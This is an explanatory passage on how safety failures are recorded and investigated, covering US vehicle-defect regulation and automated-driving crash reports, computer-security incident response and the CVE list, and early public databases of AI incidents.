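Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought this argument to a wide public in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He criticised General Motors (GM) for its Chevrolet Corvair and, according to ABC 17 News, attacked federal standards so lax that only a perfect driver could avoid an accident. GM had private detectives investigate him, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. In September Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the government set safety standards for new cars, including standards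 for protecting people in a crash. Manufacturers also had to tell owners about safety defects, but they did not have to repair them for free until Congress amended the law in 1974. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has enforced these rules since 1970.

### A census of fatal crashes

In 1975 NHTSA began recording every crash on a US public road that killed someone within 30 days. Analysts in each state combine police reports with vehicle registrations, licence records and death certificates, so each entry describes the vehicles and the road as well as the people. Researchers could now study whether one model's occupants died more often than another's, or deaths clustered on a particular kind of road.

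The census leaves out crashes that everyone survived, and it does not count safe journeys. Analysts can partly work around this by using one kind of crash as a measure of exposure. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, should prevent many crashes in which a car runs off the road, but it should make almost no difference when another vehicle hits a stationary car. Suppose one year's version of a car lacks stability control and appears in 200 fatal run-off-road crashes and 100 fatal crashes in which it was hit while stationary. The next year's version has it and appears in 90 of each. The number of run-off-road crashes for each crash in which the car was stationary has fallen from two to one, so stability control seems to have halved the run-off-road crashes. The method works only if the owners of both versions drive similarly.

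Analysts can also use an estimate like this to calculate how many lives a device has saved. Lap-and-shoulder belts cut a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%. If 55 people died wearing them, roughly 100 would have died without them, so the belts saved about 45. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) applies this reasoning to nearly every safety device introduced since about 1960 and estimates that they had saved 613,501 lives by 2012. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) counts 31 effective technologies.

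### How much of the improvement came from the rules

In 1966 about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which is 80% lower, but about 36,640 people still died that year.

Kahane's figures allow a rough division of the credit, though they cover only people inside cars and light trucks, from 1960 to 2012. Their death rate per mile fell by 81%, to 0.19 of its original level. NHTSA estimates that the average vehicle of 2012 carried a 56% lower risk of death than one of the late 1950s, so vehicle technology alone would have brought the rate down to 0.44. Everything else must then have multiplied it by

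0.19 / 0.44 = 0.43

Safer vehicles therefore contributed about as much as all the other changes combined, such as better roads, less drunk driving and faster emergency care. The vehicles' contribution depends partly on behaviour, because seat belts save only people who wear them. By 2012, after nearly every state had passed a law requiring seat belt use, 86% of people wore them.

Manufacturers also fitted some equipment before any rule required it. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63% of the net benefits of this equipment between 1968 and 2019 to federal requirements, and the rest to voluntary fitting. If the same share applies to deaths, the rules account for about a third of the fall in the death rate. This estimate may be too low, since a carmaker that expects a rule has a reason to fit the equipment early. NHTSA's *50 Years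 of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths over the same period, but buyers would have had some of that protection without the rules.

### From complaint to repair

Standards apply to a design before anyone buys the car. NHTSA relies mainly on complaints from owners to find defects that appear later, such as an engine that cuts out on a motorway for no obvious reason.

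1. She reports it to NHTSA online or by telephone and says which part she thinks is at fault.
2. A screener decides whether the complaint might involve a safety defect. If so, a specialist looks for similar complaints.
3. If the specialist finds a pattern, he proposes an investigation, and senior staff accept or reject it.
4. Investigators request the manufacturer's own complaints and warranty claims, test parts and compare the failure rate with that of similar models.
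5. If they find a safety defect, they ask for a recall. NHTSA can order one if the manufacturer refuses, and a court can enforce the order.
6. The manufacturer writes to owners, repairs the cars free of charge and reports to NHTSA how many it has repaired.

Manufacturers start many recalls themselves. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA and normally 60 days to write to owners. Historically, about a quarter of recalled vehicles have not been repaired. Some owners ignore the letter, and many letters go to people who have already sold the car.

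NHTSA both writes the safety standards and investigates defects, whereas in aviation Congress separated crash investigators from the regulator. The NTSB examines only a few road crashes each year.

### Ford, Firestone and the early-warning rules

In the 1990s the treads of some Firestone tyres began to peel off at high speed. Many of these tyres were on the Ford Explorer, a tall sport utility vehicle that could roll over when a tyre failed. In July 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, told NHTSA that he had found 21 such failures among his company's claims. NHTSA did not open an investigation. As with electrical fires in the 1880s, an insurer noticed the pattern because it paid for the damage.

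Firestone also had evidence in its injury and damage claims, and lawyers for injured families had files on dozens of crashes. Some of those lawyers kept quiet because they feared that an investigation that found no defect would weaken their cases. In 1999 Ford began replacing the tyres on Explorers in Saudi Arabia, and it did not have to tell the American regulator. After a Houston television station reported on the crashes in February 2000, viewers began to complain to NHTSA, which opened an investigation in May. Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres in August. NHTSA eventually linked 271 deaths in the United States to the tyre failures.

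Ford said that Firestone had made bad tyres, while Firestone blamed the Explorer's tendency to roll over and the low tyre pressure that Ford recommended. NHTSA found a defect in the tyres and declined to investigate the Explorer's handling.

Congress passed the TREAD Act that autumn to give NHTSA the evidence that companies had kept in their own files. Manufacturers must now report every claim or notice of a death or injury, along with quarterly counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage involving certain parts. They must also report foreign recalls of vehicles similar to those they sell in the United States.

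### The GM ignition switch

The Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car that GM introduced for 2005, had an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knee knocking against the key ring could turn it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and kept the air bags from inflating in a crash. GM began recalling the Cobalt and other models with the defect in February 2014 and expanded the recall to 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. The defect caused at least 124 deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015).

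*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, describes what happened to warnings that NHTSA had received for more than ten years.

| Date | Warning | What NHTSA did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion driver reported that his or her knee had hit the keys and stopped the engine three times | Contractors filed it partly under headlight switches |
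| April 2007 | NHTSA's own crash investigators suggested that the switch had disabled the air bags in a fatal Cobalt crash | The defects office did not review their report |
| June 2007 | GM sent a Wisconsin state trooper's report that drew the same link | Two employees read it, and neither noted the link |
| September 2007 | A screener proposed investigating air bags that had failed to inflate, citing 29 crashes and 4 deaths | A panel discussed the proposal in November, and NHTSA declined it. The screener was to monitor the problem but left in 2008, and nobody took over |
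| 2012–2013 | GM sent 13 field reports that may have concerned the defect | Staff read one before the recall. GM had switched to a file format that NHTSA's software could not open |

The trooper had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions switching off. He used public information to connect the switch to the air bags, which the agency's specialists did not do. The panel that declined the 2007 proposal thought the air bags had not deployed because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An air bag investigator also argued that the Cobalt had a similar rate of air bag complaints to comparable cars. That comparison could not have revealed the cause, because owners and GM had described the same defect as an engine, electrical or steering problem.

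In 2006 GM began using a stronger switch without changing the part number. This made the defect harder to find, and GM's own investigators could not understand why newer Cobalts behaved differently. An engineer working for the family of a dead driver discovered the change in 2013 by comparing switches. In 2015 GM paid $900 million to settle a criminal case over concealing the defect.

### What the inspector general found

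The audit concluded that the early-warning system did not do what Congress intended. A car can have more than 15,000 components, but manufacturers sorted failures into 24 broad categories, and NHTSA would not tell them which to use. The agency had the power to inspect their records but had never used it. The head of the defects office called the arrangement an "honor system". Some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" by writing "strange odor", and another failed to report about 1,700 death and injury claims.

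One employee did the first screening of all owners' complaints, about 330 a day in 2014, and spent roughly half his time on other work. If he worked eight hours a day, he had about 44 seconds for each complaint. He set aside about 90% of them. For the vehicles in the GM recall, he forwarded 27 of the 926 complaints that arrived between the start of 2013 and the recall.

NHTSA staff who interpreted the statistical tests said they had no training in statistics. The agency had not worked out what results to expect if a car had no defect, so it could not tell a real signal from random variation. Drug-safety analysts need the same kind of baseline to judge whether patients taking a drug are having more heart attacks than expected.

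Managers also preferred investigations that were likely to end in a recall, partly to keep their credibility with manufacturers. About 70% of investigations in 2011 and 2012 ended in one. Screeners responded by proposing only cases they expected managers to accept. One screener did not report a hood that could fly open while the car was moving, because managers had turned down similar proposals. In 2013, NHTSA declined 32 of 56 proposals about cars and light trucks, and left no written reason for 18 of the 32.

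The office had only 13 people to screen the data, too few to read everything closely. But more staff would not have fixed the filing errors or taught the panel how air bags worked. The audit made 17 recommendations, and the chairman of the Senate commerce committee asked about progress on them in October 2016, according to a letter from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016). In 2023, another audit by the Inspector General found that NHTSA was still missing its own deadlines for investigations.

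### Crash reports for automated driving

When a computer steers a car, a crash may not involve a driver's mistake. In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that required companies to report certain crashes involving automation. The order went to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*.

The order distinguishes between two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road at all times. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is an example. For either kind, a crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Serious crashes originally required a report within one day and an update after ten. NHTSA's *Third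 Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an inflated air bag, a towed vehicle, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person | The same, except that towing alone does not count |
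| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, and some with less | No report |

A company must report even if it learned of the crash from a newspaper and has not confirmed the details. It can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Legislators have since required developers of general-purpose AI to file reports by a deadline as well.

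In December 2024, Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relayed a Reuters report that the incoming president's advisers wanted to repeal the order as excessive data collection. The 2025 amendment kept the order but loosened it. NHTSA says the amendment reduced unnecessary burdens and kept the safety benefits. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised the decision to stop requiring reports of Level 2 crashes in which the vehicle was towed but nobody went to hospital. Those crashes can reveal the same software error as a fatal one, so NHTSA lost some useful warnings.

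The amended order runs until April 2028. NHTSA had earlier planned a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, and in 2026 it sought approval to collect the reports for three more years. It has been less willing to add other monitoring. In June 2026 it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), but it plans to develop driving tests and ways of tracking safety outcomes. In July it exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from parts of eight safety standards, on conditions that let NHTSA control how the service expands, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

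### Why the counts cannot rank companies

By late 2024 Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes, and its cars accounted for 40 of the 45 reported fatal crashes. Tesla also had far more cars with driver assistance on the road than most of its competitors, and many of them sent crash data back to the company automatically. A manufacturer whose cars don't send data may learn of a crash only if the owner calls, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. A company that monitors its cars closely can therefore look worse because it learns of more crashes.

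NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about this. It also warns of a more basic problem, which is that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. After the 2025 change, a fall in the number of Level 2 reports may also reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

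Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its mileage, which Kristofer Kusano and colleagues used in a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They divided the crashes Waymo had reported under the order by the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without anyone at the wheel up to January 2025. They compared the result with the crash rate for human drivers, based on police-reported crashes and mileage in the same cities on similar kinds of road. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

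Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any reported injury, set off an air bag or caused a suspected serious injury. The biggest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied.

Kusano and his colleagues worked for Waymo, which paid for the study. They had to estimate how many minor human crashes never reach the police, and a high estimate would make the robotaxis look safer. This matters less for crashes that set off an air bag, because drivers are unlikely to leave those unreported. The human group included drunk drivers and people in old cars, so sober drivers in new cars would be a tougher comparison. The results come mostly from city streets, not motorways, and don't cover other companies' software.

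Insurance claims offer a partial check because injured people file them independently of Waymo. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 2 injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Waymo staff worked on this study too, but the claims, like the crash data, suggest that its cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers do.

Neither study can show whether robotaxis prevent deaths. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over the distance that Kusano studied. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was below the national rate.

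### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but still hit her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) beneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

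Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with officials that day, they played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it in the video. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. It had told journalists that another driver caused the crash, which was true, but did not correct the impression that its own car had simply stopped.

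California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

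Detection took only hours because the car had recorded everything. Cruise then chose which facts to pass on. The order at least gave NHTSA a written account to compare with the video and a legal basis for punishing the omission. The fines were tiny compared with GM's investment, so the loss of the permits probably did more to warn other companies.

### Recalls by software update

Cruise corrected the fault in November 2023 by recalling 950 cars and changing their software so that they would stay still after such a collision. The change didn't require a visit to a garage. A software update can reach nearly every connected car within days or weeks, which largely solves the old problem that some owners never bring recalled cars in for repair.

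Under American law, any remedy for a safety defect is a recall, whether a mechanic replaces a part or the manufacturer sends a software update. The label matters because a recall obliges the manufacturer to describe the defect to NHTSA and tell owners about it, though Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called the word outdated for software updates. In September 2021, while NHTSA was investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles, Tesla sent out an update to help its cars detect flashing lights. It did not file a recall, and NHTSA demanded an explanation. If manufacturers could fix defects without reporting them, regulators would have trouble learning how long a danger had existed or whether other companies' cars shared it.

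A quick update can also fail to fix the problem. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States to make Autopilot check more strictly that drivers were paying attention. By the following April NHTSA had identified 20 crashes involving cars with the update and opened an investigation into whether it was adequate. Drivers had to opt in to part of the update and could easily turn that part off.

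Robotaxi companies have also had repeated failures. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 and suspended motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, they can all make the same dangerous mistake even when the fleet's average crash rate is low.

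## Computer networks: emergency teams and shared lists of weaknesses

Computers that run the same software share its flaws, so one program can exploit a flaw on thousands of networked machines overnight. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The Internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, government laboratories and military sites.

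The Morris worm spread by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using a feature that let users move between trusted computers without a password. It destroyed no files, but it made so many copies of itself that it slowed computers badly. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, puts the first sightings at 9 p.m. Eastern time. By early the next morning, the worm had infected thousands of computers.

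The people who noticed the worm had no emergency plan and did not know whom to tell, so they telephoned and faxed colleagues. Many sites disconnected from the Internet, which protected them but cut them off from messages about how to remove the worm. A friend of Morris posted an anonymous warning with instructions early on 3 November, but it took more than a day to reach most readers. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting fixes and had no specialist on site who could tell which to trust. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had published working repairs by late that night, and most sites were free of the worm by the evening of 4 November.

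Nobody was responsible for counting the infected machines either. The press reported 6,000, apparently because someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the worm had infected 10% of the institute's computers and others applied that share to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher asked users directly and estimated 1,000 to 3,000.

Within about two weeks DARPA, the defence research agency that had funded the early Internet, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. It had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call. GAO notes that CERT could only make recommendations, so it had to earn the trust of the people it advised.

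### What an emergency team does

Suppose a hospital finds that an intruder has encrypted its files and is demanding a ransom. The response team first works out how urgent the case is and asks for activity logs and a copy of the malicious program. It tells the hospital which machines to disconnect and which evidence to keep. Its analysts study the program to learn how it got in and what traces it leaves, such as the address of the server that controls it. The team then sends those traces to other hospitals so they can search their own records. If the program used a previously unknown flaw in a product, the team contacts the manufacturer.

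The controlling server is often in another country, where the team has no power to switch it off. The team then calls its counterpart there, which can contact the company hosting the server. Teams had to learn to work together in this way. After 1988, several American agencies founded their own teams, including one for the Department of Energy's more than 100,000 computers, according to the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams*. When another worm spread through NASA's network in October 1989, the teams struggled to coordinate. In 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which now has more than 700 members worldwide.

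Members label their warnings with a colour that shows how far recipients may pass them on. Recipients must keep a red warning to themselves, may share an amber one within their organisation and with clients who need it, and may share a green one with others in their field. A bank is more willing to describe a break-in if it knows the description will not reach the newspapers.

The new teams did not guarantee a fast warning. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus spread around the world by email within hours. Brock told senators in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) that the country still needed better alerts and coordination.

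### Telling the manufacturer before the public

Most software flaws are near misses when someone first finds them, because no attacker has used them yet. The finder could publish the flaw immediately, which would warn users but also attackers, or tell only the manufacturer, which might do nothing. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the manufacturer, with enough detail to reproduce it. If the manufacturer does not answer, a response team can act as a go-between.
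2. The manufacturer confirms the flaw, works out which versions have it and develops a fix.
3. The two sides agree on a publication date. CERT's default since 2000 has been 45 days after the first report, and Google's research team, Project Zero, gives manufacturers 90.
4. The manufacturer releases the fix and a public description on the same day, usually with credit to the finder.
5. Users install the fix.

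The deadline exists because manufacturers used to leave flaws unrepaired. More than a month after the Morris worm, several had reportedly still not fixed the flaws it used. One manufacturer told GAO that a single repair could require about 12 versions for different machines, and that distributing it could cost millions of dollars. A fixed deadline can also do harm. In January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw when its 90 days ran out, although Microsoft had asked it to wait two more days for a scheduled fix. Microsoft said this put customers at risk for the sake of a rule. Google argued that manufacturers would miss deadlines if they expected exceptions.

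Coordination is harder when many products share a flaw. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found that attackers could corrupt the system that translates website names into numerical addresses and send people to fake sites. The main manufacturers met in secret in March and released their fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky had hoped to keep the details private for another month while network operators installed the fixes, but other researchers worked out the flaw and published it within two weeks.

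Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw, then break into computers that do not yet have the fix. Berkeley released a fix for a file-transfer program in October 1988, and over the next two months intruders used the flaw to enter computers at several sites. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they got in through machines whose manufacturer had not yet supplied a fix. The research organisation MITRE had installed the fix on many of its computers but missed the one that the intruders found.

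Governments now encourage organisations to set up a channel for these private reports. In July 2026, American agencies and partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands published joint guidance on setting one up (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

### One number for each flaw

In the 1990s security companies used different names for the same flaw, so a customer with two scanning programs could not easily tell whether they had found two problems or the same one twice. In 1999 MITRE began a shared list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) gives the example of CVE-2024-43573, a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2024. Hundreds of organisations, including software manufacturers and national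 agencies, can assign numbers. Entries should list the affected products and versions, so that a company's software can compare them with what the company has installed.

The US government pays for the list, although companies and governments around the world use it. On 15 April 2025 a leaked letter from MITRE revealed that its contract would expire the next day. The existing entries would have stayed online, but MITRE would have added no new ones. That night CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, used an option in the contract to keep the programme running. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) reports that the contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension was for 11 months.

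The scare prompted several alternatives. Members of the programme's board announced a non-profit foundation to take it over, two engineers from Luxembourg's response centre and Google introduced a decentralised numbering system, and the EU's cybersecurity agency launched its own database. More lists would make the loss of one sponsor less damaging, but if each list used its own numbers, security staff would face the same confusion as in the 1990s. An international foundation with several funders would avoid both problems, as long as the funders could agree on who ran it.

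The US government has so far made its support for the programme steadier. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) heard that the programme faced no sudden loss of funding in March. A member again asked to see the contract, but the programme's secretariat, which MITRE provides, said it could not share it. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, cites unnamed sources who say the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, describes a plan to write CISA's role into law. These changes make another sudden lapse less likely, but the list would still depend on one government.

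The list also has to cover many more flaws, partly because AI models have become good at finding them. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by 18 September, or over 250 a day, which is more than any hospital's computer staff could read. CISA therefore keeps a much shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and federal agencies must fix those by set dates.

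Other users need software to sort the entries, which works only if the entries are complete. In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve their quality. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), one critic, Tom Alrich, said the plan ignored the biggest problem: a growing share of new entries lack a machine-readable name for the affected software. Without that name, a scanner cannot match an entry to a company's computers, just as the kettle manufacturer could not trace faulty handles without a batch number.

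### Warnings between competitors

The same criminals often attack several banks in turn, so each bank gains if all of them share warnings about new frauds, even though it might prefer to keep its own discoveries from rivals. In 1998 President Clinton called on industries to set up centres for sharing warnings, and American banks opened theirs in 1999. NERC, which writes the reliability standards for the North American grid, runs the electricity industry's centre.

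A member sends its centre the traces of an attack, such as a malicious email's sender and attachment. The centre can remove the member's name, check the details and pass them to other members, whose software blocks the same email. American airlines pool flight data in a similar way, and companies that share attack data have similar fears. They worry that customers will sue them over what they reveal, or that regulators will treat cooperation between competitors as collusion. A 2015 law protected American companies from both risks when they shared such warnings under its rules. Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it only temporarily.

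Members can also receive warnings without contributing any. Small organisations often lack the staff to do either, and an attacker may use a small supplier to get into a large company.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

The security software that companies install to keep out intruders usually has deep access to their computers. CrowdStrike, an American security company, regularly sent its customers small data files that helped its software recognise new kinds of attack. One of these files caused what was probably the largest computer outage in history, with no attacker involved.

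| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike sends out the file, and Windows computers that load it begin to crash |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws the file |
| 20 July | Microsoft estimates that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, fewer than 1% of the total |
| 25 July | CrowdStrike says that over 97% of its Windows installations are working again |

The file was available for 78 minutes and disabled an average of about 109,000 computers a minute. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some emergency call centres stopped working. The file disabled only a small share of Windows devices, but large organisations that run essential services were the most likely to have bought the software.

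CrowdStrike's software expected 21 values but received only 20. Earlier files had made it ignore the last value, so the mismatch had caused no trouble in testing or in months of use. The new file required the software to check that value, so it tried to read memory it was not allowed to access. Because the software ran at the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. A program meant to catch bad files had its own error and let this one through.

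CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But the company sent its data files to everyone at once, because a customer without the latest file might miss a new attack. A staged rollout sends a change to a small group first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If an update for 10 million machines had gone first to 0.1% of them, a fault like this one would have crashed at most 10,000 before engineers stopped the rollout. The engineers would have had to watch for machines that stopped sending data, because a crashed computer cannot report the failure.

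Even an hour's delay at each stage would have helped, since the crashes began almost immediately. Rarer faults are harder to catch. If an update crashed only 1 machine in 10,000, the first group would have a 37% chance of having no crashes, and the full rollout would then crash about 1,000 machines. The rule of three applies to a staged rollout as it does to a trial of a new medicine.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet loaded it. Many that had loaded it crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction. Staff had to go to each one, start it in a special mode and delete the file, often after finding a long recovery key for the encrypted disk. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. A rollback, the return to an earlier version, has to work on a machine that the update has broken. For example, a computer could keep the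 last file that worked and go back to it automatically after two failed starts. To find out whether this works, engineers have to break some test machines deliberately.

CrowdStrike afterwards began to release its data files in stages, gave customers control over when they received them and added the missing checks.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In February 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB, to investigate major computer incidents. Its part-time members were senior officials and experts from private companies. The board could not demand documents or testimony, fine anyone or order changes, so it depended on companies to cooperate. The department asked Congress to give the board subpoena power, but Congress did not act. The government also influenced what the board investigated. The president's order had told it to begin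 with the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian spies had entered federal agencies through a software update, but the department gave it a different case and it never reviewed SolarWinds.

Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people in 2023, including the US commerce secretary. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the company's servers issue a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key created in 2016 and could forge passes. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier, but it had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after a replacement caused a major outage. A separate flaw let this key, which was meant for personal accounts, open the accounts of government departments.

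The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, about a month after the earliest known access. It had paid Microsoft extra for detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. Customers without those logs had little chance of noticing. Microsoft later made more of them available at no extra charge.

The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. It also got Microsoft to correct a September 2023 statement about how the hackers had probably obtained the key. Microsoft had told the board by November that the statement was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. In June 2024 Microsoft's president told a congressional committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report.

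Microsoft had good reasons to cooperate, since the government is one of its largest customers and government officials were among the victims. A company with weaker reasons could have refused. Some of the board's members also worked for Microsoft's competitors, and the deputy chair, a Google executive, did not take part in this review.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the review board. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had entered American telephone networks, and its members had to stop before they could report. A department could empty the board with a memo, whereas only a new law can abolish the NTSB, because Congress created it by law. A bill described by Executive Gov would create a permanent board, with subpoena power, for cyber and AI incidents.

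### A reporting rule still under review

Critical infrastructure companies in the United States do not yet have a general duty to report computer intrusions. A law Congress passed in March 2022 will require them to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA issues a final rule. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) describes how the agency proposed a rule in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finalizing it and its own target of May 2026. CISA also missed the September target, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 11 November.

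The proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies object to its breadth, cost and overlap with other rules. About 72,000 of these organisations are defence contractors that already report to the Department of Defense, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). Under the law, a report to another agency counts if that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

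Unlike the Cyber Safety Review Board, CISA will be able to issue subpoenas to organisations that fail to report. But the 72 hours start only when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has happened. The rule therefore limits the notification lag but not the detection lag. It would not have shortened the month that hackers spent reading officials' email before the State Department noticed.

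## Public records of AI failures and the first reporting laws

In late 2018 the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor began collecting cases in which AI systems had harmed people. Security staff already had a shared list of software flaws, and airlines could learn from decades of crash investigations, but companies building chatbots or hiring tools had no shared record of how earlier ones had failed. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies were repeating the same mistakes as a result. His AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020.

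Anyone can submit a case, usually by sending a link to a news article. Human editors group the articles about one event and decide whether it fits the database's definition. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database and 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors sent 84% of the submissions, and most of them send in stories they happen to read. The database therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people notices.

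The AIAAIC repository, which began in 2019, also accepts submissions from the public. Its initials stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automated the work for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news-tracking service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the monitor held 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents, six times as many incidents as McGregor's database.

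Part of that difference comes from double counting. The OECD's software compares articles within a four-day window, so it can count a death in March and the family's lawsuit in October as two incidents. It also includes general articles about a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had contributed to self-harm, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed the duplicates and the general articles, three cases remained.

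### What never reaches a database

Even so, these databases miss far more harm than they double-count. A case gets in only if someone notices the harm, realises that an AI system caused it, keeps a record and tells somebody else. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If each of these six filters removed half of the cases that reached it, only 1 in 64 would get into the database.

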